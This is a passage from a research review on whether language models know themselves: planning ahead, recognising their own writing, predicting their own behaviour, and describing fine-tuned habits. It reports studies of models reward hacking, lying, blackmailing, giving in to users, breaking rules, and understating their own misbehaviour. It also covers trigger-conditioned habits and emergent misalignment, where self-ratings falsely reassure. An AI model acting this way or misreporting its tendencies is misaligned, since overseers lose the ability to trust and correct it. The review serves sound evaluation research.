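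The plan at the line break may appear only in larger models, but size is not sufficient, since Llama-3.1-70B lacks it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for this plan in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one version of the test, he injected a word at the line break in Gemma 2 2B. The model began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not change. The injection was strong enough to control the next word but did not create a plan for the rest of the line.

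Models also plan over shorter distances. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model chose "an" reliably. When they switched off its features for the planned word, it chose "an" less often. When they strengthened the same features in smaller models that had failed, those models improved. Maar and colleagues also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models they tested by changing the planned answer.

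### Settling on an answer in advance

Models sometimes settle on a topic, not just a word, before writing it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. The post-trained model kept choosing the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied much more. A strong habit could explain this without a plan. But when the researchers began the reply with a different topic, such as haggis, the post-trained model became less certain about the words that followed than when the user had asked for haggis. The base model became more certain, as expected if naming a topic simply narrows what could come next.

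A model that reasons in writing can work out its answer before giving it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that probes could often read the final answers of ordinary instruction-tuned models before the models had written any reasoning, and that changing the models' activations could change those answers. In GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, the probes did much worse on all but one set of questions. Changing its activations had almost no effect on its answers, even on the set where the probes did well. The study suggests that models trained this way work out most of their answers in the written reasoning.

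Reasoning models can still make some decisions early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes could predict, before the visible reasoning began, whether a model would call a tool such as a search engine. Pushing the activations toward or away from a tool call shifted this decision, and the reasoning tended to match the new decision. Whether to use a tool may be obvious from the request, while the answer to a hard question usually is not.

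These experiments support a limited self-model. The representation of "rabbit" at the line break concerns the model's own future output, and the model uses it to write the line. It resembles Anscombe's shopping list more than the detective's record, because it helps cause the model to write the word. But it need not represent the word as something the model itself will write. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features for planned words seem to represent just the word, whether or not the model plans to use it.

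### Telling one's own text from someone else's

A person can recognise her own essay because she remembers writing it. A language model that reads its own text in a new conversation has no such memory, so it has to judge from the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this "amnesic authorship attribution". Its test separates recognising one's own writing from matching passages by author, two skills that are easy to confuse. In one task, a model sees a passage it wrote and one a person wrote, and has to say which is its own. In another, it sees a new pair by the same two authors and has to match each passage to the one in the first pair that shares its author. It could do this by style alone, without knowing that either style was its own.

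Studies disagree on whether language models can recognise their own writing. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models could recognise their own news summaries. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 73.5% without any training for the task. As fine-tuning improved the models' self-recognition, they favoured their own summaries more. Lindsey notes that, in the same year, Laine and colleagues also found some models recognised their own text clearly more often than chance. But Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition across ten models, which tended to pick whichever answer they judged best.

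Most later tests found little evidence that models recognise their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written various texts. Each model had written about a tenth of them, so it could score about 90% by always saying no, but most did worse. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models scored close to chance. Barkhordar and Thapa add that the models' guesses clustered on a few famous model families.

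Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether five commercial models could recognise computer code they had written. When shown one solution to a problem and asked whether it was theirs, the models averaged between 49% and 58% accuracy across their own and other models' code, where chance is 50%. When shown two solutions, one of them their own, most of the models tended to claim the longer one, so their accuracy depended on whose solution was longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own code 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3's, which was usually shorter, but only 32% of the time against GPT-5's, which was usually longer. Across 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer.

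The researchers then removed comments and standardised the names and formatting. Accuracy fell to around chance in ten of the twelve results they retested, and the other two still followed differences in length. A classifier trained on the code could still tell most of the authors apart, so the code still contained evidence of authorship that the models did not use. An early version of one test mistakenly listed the authors' names in the same order as their solutions, and most models scored between 86% and 99%.

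### Recognising a famous style

The newest models are much better at identifying who wrote a text, including when the writer is another model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models who had written each one. On texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both named the right company 98% of the time. Their similar accuracy leaves little room for either model to have special knowledge of its own writing.

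They cited style in their explanations, associating Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, GPT with hedged claims, and Gemini with clichés and invented sources. Claude Fable 5.2 could also recognise human authors, and named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews. A reader can recognise a familiar author's style without being that author.

Models also attributed text to famous companies when they did not recognise the author. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic, regardless of who had written the text. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Argon attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. These texts do seem to resemble Claude's, since they share some of its stylistic habits, perhaps because the developers trained both models on Claude's output. A Claude model that relied on style to recognise its own writing would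 therefore claim text it had not written.

Even the best models rarely identified which version had written a text. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, did not name the right model for any text written by the 24 models released that year. It usually named an older model from the correct company. We would expect this if models learn about AI writing from published examples, because few examples of a new model's writing exist when its developer trains it.

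### Low surprise

A language model has one piece of evidence about its own writing that a reader without its weights lacks. It can compute how likely it would have been to write each token. The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. In the Bergen example, the model began with "It" with probability 0.6 and "Bergen" with probability 0.4. Using natural logarithms, "It" has a surprise of 0.51 and "Bergen" 0.92, so the average surprise of the model's own first word is

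0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 ≈ 0.67

This average is called the entropy, and it measures the model's uncertainty about the next word. The average surprise would be higher, at 0.84, if another author wrote the text and began with "Bergen" 80% of the time. If that author always began with "It", the average would be 0.51, which is lower than for the model's own writing. Low surprise is therefore a useful clue that the model wrote a text, but predictable text by someone else can have even lower surprise.

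G. and Lindsey found that this kind of familiarity affects how models continue a text. They tested five post-trained models from different developers on their own and one another's answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the others'. Because all five showed this difference, it cannot be just that one model wrote especially predictable text. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was essentially absent in a base model, and appeared after that model was trained on examples of good replies.

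To test whether surprise helps to cause this, the researchers added single tokens to a fixed text. If H is the entropy before the new token, S is the token's surprise and ΔH is the change in entropy afterwards, their results roughly fit

ΔH/H = a(S − H)/H + β

with a greater than zero. A token more surprising than the model expected therefore tends to make it less certain about what comes next. In a chat, β was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction that represents high surprise, the entropy rose.

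Models do not seem to rely on this signal when asked about authorship. G. and Lindsey cite Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that low surprise poorly predicted which texts Llama-3-8B-Instruct claimed as its own. When G. and Lindsey asked a larger Llama model whether someone else had begun its answer, its report did not depend on the representation of surprise either. Like the typists, whose fingers slowed after errors they did not report, the models responded to a difference that their answers did not reflect.

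A model's activations provide more evidence that it wrote a text than low surprise alone does. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained classifiers on models' activations while the models read news summaries, some written by themselves and some by people. The classifiers identified the models' own summaries better than a method based only on surprise. But the success of these probes does not show that the models use the information.

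Ackerman and Panickssery came closest to finding a representation of text as the model's own. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), they found a direction in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and by pushing the activations either way along it, they could make the model claim or deny having written almost any text. The model can therefore represent a text as its own and use that representation in its answers. But Barkhordar and Thapa report that the model largely lost its ability to distinguish its own text from other models' once the texts were the same length, so it seems to have relied mainly on length to identify text as its own.

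## Whether a language model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider

Besides testing whether language models recognise their own existing writing, researchers ask them to predict replies they have not yet written, and compare these predictions with an outsider's. Models trained to predict themselves have predicted simple features of their short replies, such as the second letter, better than outsiders. But outsiders have done at least as well at predicting how often a model would lie or give in to a user.

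### The cross-prediction test

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, developed the comparison that most later work uses or criticises. In one of their examples, a model reads "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and replies "Togo". The test has five steps:

1. The researchers record the model's replies to many questions like this one.
2. In separate conversations, they quote each question and ask about a property of the reply the model would give, such as its second letter. Here the correct answer is "o".
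3. They fine-tune the model on about 30,000 of these questions and correct answers. The result is M1.
4. They fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of questions about M1's replies.
5. They give both models unfamiliar tasks and compare how well each predicts M1.

The researchers ask for a property of M1's reply because M1 could produce the whole reply just by answering the quoted question. Neither model may write out its reasoning first. Both models have been trained on a record of M1's behaviour, but only M1 has the weights that produce that behaviour. If M1 predicts itself better than the other model does, it seems to be using something that the record does not contain. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. They also run the test with the roles swapped, so that one model's greater ability cannot explain both results.

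### What trained models could predict

The training tasks included completing sentences from Wikipedia, continuing lists of countries or colours, and choosing between options in business dilemmas. The test tasks included continuing lists of animals and answering exam questions. After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

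More training data did not close the gap. In a further test, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples. Telling the outsider in the questions that it was predicting another model also made little difference.

Before training, the models scored about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. But they refused about half of the questions about hypothetical replies, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Some of the improvement after training may therefore come from refusing less often.

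The trained models could also partly predict how likely their different replies were. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then give a 70% probability that the second letter of its reply will be "a". The training examples contained only the reply each model gave at temperature 0, with no information about the alternatives. Even so, Llama's predicted probabilities for the second letter were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for the outsider. But Llama did worse than the outsider at predicting which value its choice would favour.

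To test whether M1 was just remembering its record, Binder and colleagues changed its behaviour. They fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about what GPT-4o itself would reply. This also changed GPT-4o's replies to other prompts. Where a reply had changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If it had just been remembering its record, its predictions should have matched the old replies more often than the new ones. The effect was weaker in Llama and GPT-3.5, and training on more of Claude's replies made models lose the ability to predict themselves.

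Even the trained models were poor at predicting the later words of their replies. GPT-4o predicted the first word correctly 61.6% of the time, the second 15.1% and the third 8.6%. In the Bergen example, the ordinary forward pass gives the probabilities of the first word, but the second word depends on which first word the model picks. Binder and colleagues speculate that a model simulates its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. For example, if asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it would arrive at "Fuji" and then at "u". This would explain why most models could not predict the length of a reply, the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?"

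The training also transferred poorly to the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. GPT-4o's overall score rose only from 47% to 48%, though its score on Predict Tokens, a task that closely resembles the training, rose from 26% to 41%.

### Does similarity explain the advantage?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object to the cross-prediction test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model is always more similar to itself than to another model, so its guesses may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to that behaviour. Similarly, a man who predicts everyone's lunch order, including his own, by thinking about what he would order will predict himself best, his brother fairly well and a stranger badly. To rule out this explanation, the outsider should be a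 model nearly identical to the one being predicted.

They tested 21 open-weight models, including some that differed only in the random numbers they started training with. Each test used two sentences that were almost the same, one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The researchers first measured which sentence a model was more likely to write:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

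where P(S) is the probability that the model gives to sentence S. Then they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable. They used the probabilities of its possible answers to calculate a second preference, ΔMeta. When a question presented both sentences, they asked it in both orders, to cancel any tendency to pick the first option.

If a model's answers draw on privileged access to its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches the ΔDirect of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either on the 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed or when they asked which of two words better continued a text. After controlling for similarity between models, they found that models matched themselves slightly less well than expected.

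This control has a weakness, because it would find no extra self-advantage even in a model with perfect access to its own probabilities. If the model's answers reproduced those probabilities perfectly, they would match another model's probabilities exactly as closely as the two models' probabilities matched each other, so similarity would explain every result.

The correlations before this adjustment are better evidence. In the grammar experiment, a model's answers correlated weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25. The correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was only about 0.03 lower on average. The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, so they seem to have drawn on general knowledge of English that was largely separate from what made them more likely to write one sentence than the other.

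These experiments do not directly contradict the earlier ones. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and they asked about English rather than about what the model would write. To apply their objection to the cross-prediction test, researchers could fine-tune a near-copy of M1 on a record of M1's behaviour. If the near-copy predicted M1 as well as M1 did, similarity would be enough to explain M1's advantage.

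### Self-prediction without fine-tuning

Naphade and colleagues looked for a self-advantage in models with no special training. Their Introspect-Bench, released in March 2026, has four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| K-th word | Predict a particular word of its reply |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict how it would choose after reasoning in writing |
| Prompt reconstruction | Work out which of several similar questions led to a given reply |
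| Heads-Up | Write ten clues to a secret word so that a new copy of itself can guess the word |

The prompts were open-ended and different models replied to them differently, so a standard answer would not be enough to predict a model's reply. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage. But the Heads-Up task was too easy to distinguish the models well, since all of them scored above 90%.

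The outsiders in this comparison were at a disadvantage because the researchers did not train them on the target model's replies. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it averages all the other models or only the best-scoring ones, and an average of all of them would be easier to beat.

The dilemmas task came closest to testing knowledge of a longer process. Naphade and colleagues kept 196 dilemmas on which three other models disagreed strongly. For each, they compared three sets of probabilities for the two options: the model's choice after written reasoning (p), its prediction of that choice without reasoning (p′), and its immediate choice (p\*). They measured the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

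KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

Suppose a model chooses option A with probability 0.8 after reasoning, predicts 0.7 and would immediately choose A with probability 0.5. Then

KL(p‖p′) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.03

KL(p‖p\*) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

On average, the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that models have access to their long-term behaviour.

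A simpler explanation is that the prediction prompt may have led the model to consider the dilemma more carefully by telling it that it would soon reason step by step. The researchers' analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. That model spread its attention more evenly over the text when it predicted its reasoned choice than when it chose immediately, and they conjecture that this produces a broader analysis. More careful consideration would bring a model's prediction closer to its reasoned choice without requiring any self-knowledge. Asking the model how AI systems in general would choose after reasoning would help to test this, but the benchmark has no such generic-subject control. It also doesn't control for similarity between models or estimate how well a perfect predictor could score.

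### Predicting rates of conduct

Blandfort and Pawar used all but one of these controls in their study from September 2026. It covers twelve model entries: six small or medium-sized models, and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with and without written reasoning. The nine evaluations measured how often a model

- favoured some demographic groups in decisions such as loans
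- used a forbidden tool under pressure
- answered exam questions correctly
- gave in to a user's pushback
- chose wrong exam answers that earned more points
- broke an airline's rules for a demanding customer
- passed such a customer to a human
- lied under pressure
- blackmailed someone, leaked information or let someone die when its goals were under threat

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as different exam subjects. The researchers measured a rate for each condition and calculated the correlation r between the measured and predicted rates. An r of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates. If a model predicted the same rate for every condition, they set its r to 0.

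Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are noisy. If a model gives in on 6 of 20 questions, its true rate could easily be 20% or 40%. The researchers estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that someone who knew the true rates would achieve. This ceiling is the square root of the measurements' reliability, the correlation expected between two repeated sets of measurements. A reliability of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.9. They excluded cases with a reliability below 0.5, and cases where a model never misbehaved, which left no variation to predict.

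They also estimated how much there was to know about each model in particular. Let c be the noise ceiling and r_pool the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The share of its reliable variation that other models do not explain is

1 − (r_pool/c)²

The share was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules but only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models do poorly in the same subjects. We therefore learn little if a model has no self-advantage in predicting its exam results, since almost nothing about those results is specific to that model.

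### The pushback test with every control

The sycophancy evaluation shows how the controls work together. For each exam subject, it measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

When the researchers described this situation to Llama-3.3-70B and asked how often it would change its answer, it predicted 0% for every subject. It also predicted 0% when they asked about a capable AI assistant. When they showed it the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The average behaviour of the other models correlated more strongly with Llama's behaviour, at 0.37.

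The averages over all the models give a similar result:

| Basis of the prediction | Pushback (r) | All evaluations (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Description, asked about "you" | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| The model reads its own record | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reads the same record | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Exact questions, asked about "you" | 0.37 | 0.24 |
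| Exact questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Exact questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.67 | 0.53 |

A model predicts its own behaviour better when given its record on other subjects, but it has no advantage over an outsider with the same record. Claude Sonnet 4, given that record, did just as well on pushback and better overall. When six models read one another's records, they predicted themselves no better than they predicted the others.

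The 0.35 for other models' answers makes the models look worse at self-prediction than they are, because averaging several answers removes some of their individual errors. In a fairer comparison, which used one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, an advantage of 0.02.

A generic question might still lead a model to imagine itself, especially if the description before it uses the word "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person. With the exact questions, predictions about "you" then scored 0.37 and predictions about AI in general scored 0.38. (These figures cover fewer models and evaluations than the table does.)

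After the researchers removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated weakly with its own behaviour, at 0.12 across all evaluations and 0.21 for pushback. But a model could also achieve these correlations by reading the questions well, without knowing anything about itself. In a more direct check, the researchers took the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI in general. If the first answer contained self-knowledge, this difference should predict how the model departs from the average, but it did not.

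The frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably better than the smaller models', but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement.

### Why "you" makes the answer more flattering

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they were given the exact questions. Models given only a description also predicted exam scores 7 points higher for themselves, so they were not simply giving lower numbers whenever the question said "you".

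The wording of the question seems to change the kind of answer the model gives. In the pushback test, a model asked what it would do tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and predict exactly 0%. When asked about a typical assistant, the same model may reason that training has taught assistants to take the user's confidence seriously, and predict 100%. In Anscombe's terms, the first answer is closer to an intention and the second to a prediction from evidence.

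More explicit questions could make the denials stronger. When the researchers explained that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points, one Google model's average prediction of its own reward hacking fell from 75% to 0%. They also tried asking indirectly, including with a survey technique in which the model says only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in. This sometimes produced more admissions but did not generally make the predictions more accurate. The experiments cannot fully distinguish between a model that doesn't know its tendencies and one that knows them but misreports them.

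People also describe themselves too favourably, but in Epley and Dunning's research they still predicted individual differences better for themselves than for their peers. The language models showed the same bias without a comparable advantage in predicting themselves.

### Training a model on its own record

Models may lack self-knowledge because nobody trains them to have it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on how often they had answered "yes" to various kinds of question. They then tested the models on the difference between how often a model endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" and when it meant answering "no". This difference varies a lot between models, so a model cannot predict it well from what AI assistants usually do.

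All four models learned to predict their own gaps much better on kinds of question they had not trained on, but the training also changed the gaps. The student created the same problem for whoever forecast her missed deadline. A model can learn that it says "yes" 80% of the time and, because of that training, start saying it 65% of the time, so its prediction would describe its old behaviour. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85).

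In Blandfort and Pawar's table, the predictions of Llama, whose behaviour changed the most, correlated at 0.93 with its new behaviour and only 0.74 with its old behaviour. This suggests that Llama was describing its new behaviour, although Blandfort and Pawar say that it also partly described its old behaviour. A model's predictions can therefore sometimes match its new behaviour, as GPT-4o's did after training on Claude's replies. Researchers still have to measure a model's behaviour again after this kind of training.

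Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After training, the correlation between Llama's reports about its demographic bias and its actual behaviour rose by 0.22. But Llama had also become more typical, so the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's rose by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge. The gains in all four models did not extend to most of the other evaluations.

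### Can both results be right?

The positive and negative results mostly concern different things. Binder and colleagues asked about one reply to one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. The latter also trained models on 30,000 questions about single replies, much as the former had done:

| Model | Accuracy on single replies, before → after | Correlation of self-reports with rates, before → after |
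|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Training made the models much better at predicting single replies but hardly any better at describing their tendencies. These results don't compare the models' predictions with an outsider's predictions of the same replies. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a quoted prompt makes the model compute something about its reply, so training only has to teach it to report what is already in its activations. By their account, no single forward pass computes how often the model would give in across hundreds of conversations. Researchers could test this by checking whether a probe can read from a model's activations how often it behaves in a given way.

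The results may also disagree partly because models differ from one another more on some tasks than on others. Both tests of single replies used prompts that different models answer differently, so self-knowledge could improve the predictions. But a lack of variation between models cannot explain all of the negative results. On the demographic decisions, about three-quarters of the reliable variation was specific to each model, and the models saw everything that defined each decision. They still predicted their own decisions no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general (0.26 in both cases).

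Training is the third difference. The strongest self-advantage appeared only after fine-tuning. Introspect-Bench found a self-advantage without fine-tuning, but similarity could explain that result. Models may therefore have usable information about their next reply that they do not report until they are trained to.

A model might have a real advantage in predicting its single replies without representing itself. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models exam questions and asked how another model would do, the predictions matched the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). A model seems to start working out its own answer when it reads a question, and this influences its prediction about any model. M1 could beat M2 in the same way, by working out its own reply and reporting a letter from it. M2 cannot do this, so M1 has information that an outsider lacks.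 But M1 would not need to represent the reply as its own, just as Claude could plan to write "rabbit" without representing the word as something it was going to write.

### Which self the answers describe

If a model's account of itself fits other models equally well, the "I" in that account does not usefully refer to the network's own policy. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models apply to themselves a theory of AI assistants, probably learned from text about them. On the forbidden-tools evaluation, every model they asked predicted essentially zero misuse for every model they named, including itself. When they asked about exam accuracy without showing the questions, predictions varied with the model named, but models predicted themselves (0.16) about as well as one another (0.15).

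The account could also describe how developers want the Assistant to behave. Different companies train their assistants towards similar standards, so this would also explain why the models' answers are so alike. Both explanations could be true, because a model can learn from the same text how assistants behave and how they should behave. A user still needs the measured rate to know whether to expect the model to hold firm.

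A general theory can still predict an individual model well if the model is typical. Other models' behaviour predicted reward hacking with a correlation of 0.89, so someone who knew only how AI assistants generally behave could predict reward hacking in any one of them fairly well. For breaking the airline's rules, the correlation was −0.09, and none of the other methods did much better. When developers cannot test a model directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking about AI agents in general, but neither method would show developers that their own model was unusual.

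## Whether language models can describe habits they were trained into

A language model may describe itself by repeating what it has learned about AI assistants in general. To rule this out, researchers can fine-tune a model on examples that show a new habit without naming it, then ask about the habit in a fresh conversation. The model cannot repeat a description from the examples, because they contain none. It also cannot infer the habit by rereading its own choices, because they are not in the conversation.

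### Risky choices and insecure code

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Tell me about yourself*. In one experiment, they trained models to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over smaller guaranteed rewards, without labeling either option as risky in the training examples. According to Lindsey, a trained model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" Betley, Bao and colleagues also trained models to write code with security flaws. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained this way could state "The code I write is insecure".

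A third experiment used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get another player to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing its aim. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to name or define the word it wanted the user to say.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated all three experiments with open-weight models. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models described their habit in 100% of answers about risk, 82% about code, and 72% and 68% about two secret words.

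Models have more trouble describing a habit that appears only under certain conditions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. It learned the habit almost perfectly, but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had one. Betley and colleagues had more success with this test.

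### How small a change is enough

Most of these experiments use a low-rank adapter, a cheap form of fine-tuning. A layer of the network multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a large grid of weights W. The adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner grids, B and A:

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

Here h is the layer's output, α sets the adapter's strength, and r is the adapter's rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,000.

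At rank 1, A reduces the input to a single number, and the adapter adds B multiplied by that number. The adapter can therefore push the activations in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the text. A steering vector is simpler still, because it is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations regardless of the text.

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on risky or safe choices produced something close to a steering vector. They trained an adapter in one layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 positions, half of them in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions almost all lay along the same line. For a model trained to choose safely, the tokens most associated with this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". A steering vector they trained directly worked as well as the adapter.

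Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to the other habits. Their figures show how often the models described the habit correctly:

| Habit | Rank-32 adapter in every layer | Rank-1 adapter in one layer | Trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

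The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. A vector from the risk experiment produced correct descriptions of insecure code at most 22% of the time, and vectors from the code experiment did no better on risky choices. If fine-tuning had switched on a model's general ability to describe itself, the vectors should have been more similar.

### A push towards a topic

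Wang and colleagues propose that the model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them for many tasks, and that fine-tuning pushes its activations towards the concept, which changes both its choices and its answers. A push towards risk would make the model more likely to choose the gamble and to answer "risk" when someone asks "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" If so, the answer may not draw on any information about the model's own behaviour.

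Lindsey interprets the same result as a sign that models' knowledge of their habits comes partly from introspection. A steering vector changes the model's current activations but not its weights, so the answer must depend on the model's internal state. But the answer would also depend on that state if the vector simply made the model more likely to mention risk. The generic-subject control would help separate these explanations, because a vector that changed the model's answers about other AI systems just as much would be promoting the topic of risk. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues provide are only about the model itself.

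Steering a model can also change what it reports without changing what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built steering vectors for risk-taking from several sources and tested them on four open-weight models. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, and behaviour with two games in which a player earns points by turning over cards or pumping up a balloon and risks losing those points. They counted an effect only if it was much larger than that of random vectors.

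| Source of the vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or personalities | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

The instructions seemed to affect both how much risk-taking the model reported and how much risk it took, but they contained phrases such as "as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed such cues from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. In 69–89% of the combinations they tried, adding two vectors together made a model report less risk-taking while taking more risks, or the reverse.

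These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose vector came from choices but changed self-reports. The variety of the choices may explain the difference. Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors each came from one game and kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they probably contained little about risk in general. Wang and colleagues trained on many kinds of scenarios, and a general concept of risk would fit all of them. If this is right, a model can describe a habit when training has linked the habit to a concept it already has words for.

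### A push towards a character

Fine-tuning may also change the character that the network plays. A model trained on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, often becomes harmful in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Marks and colleagues, the training makes the Assistant a more malicious character. Such a character might also call itself malicious, and this self-report would be accurate even if the model had not examined its own behaviour.

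Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to undo the damage with correct answers or secure code. Harmfulness and self-rated misalignment both began close to zero, on scales from 0 to 1:

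| Latest fine-tuning | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| False trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. But the self-ratings could give false reassurance. After training on correct trivia, the two smaller models rated themselves much less misaligned but were still considerably more harmful than at the start.

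Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a larger gap. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of bad examples and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fit it better. The models trained on risky financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when these last three models answered each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful response to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

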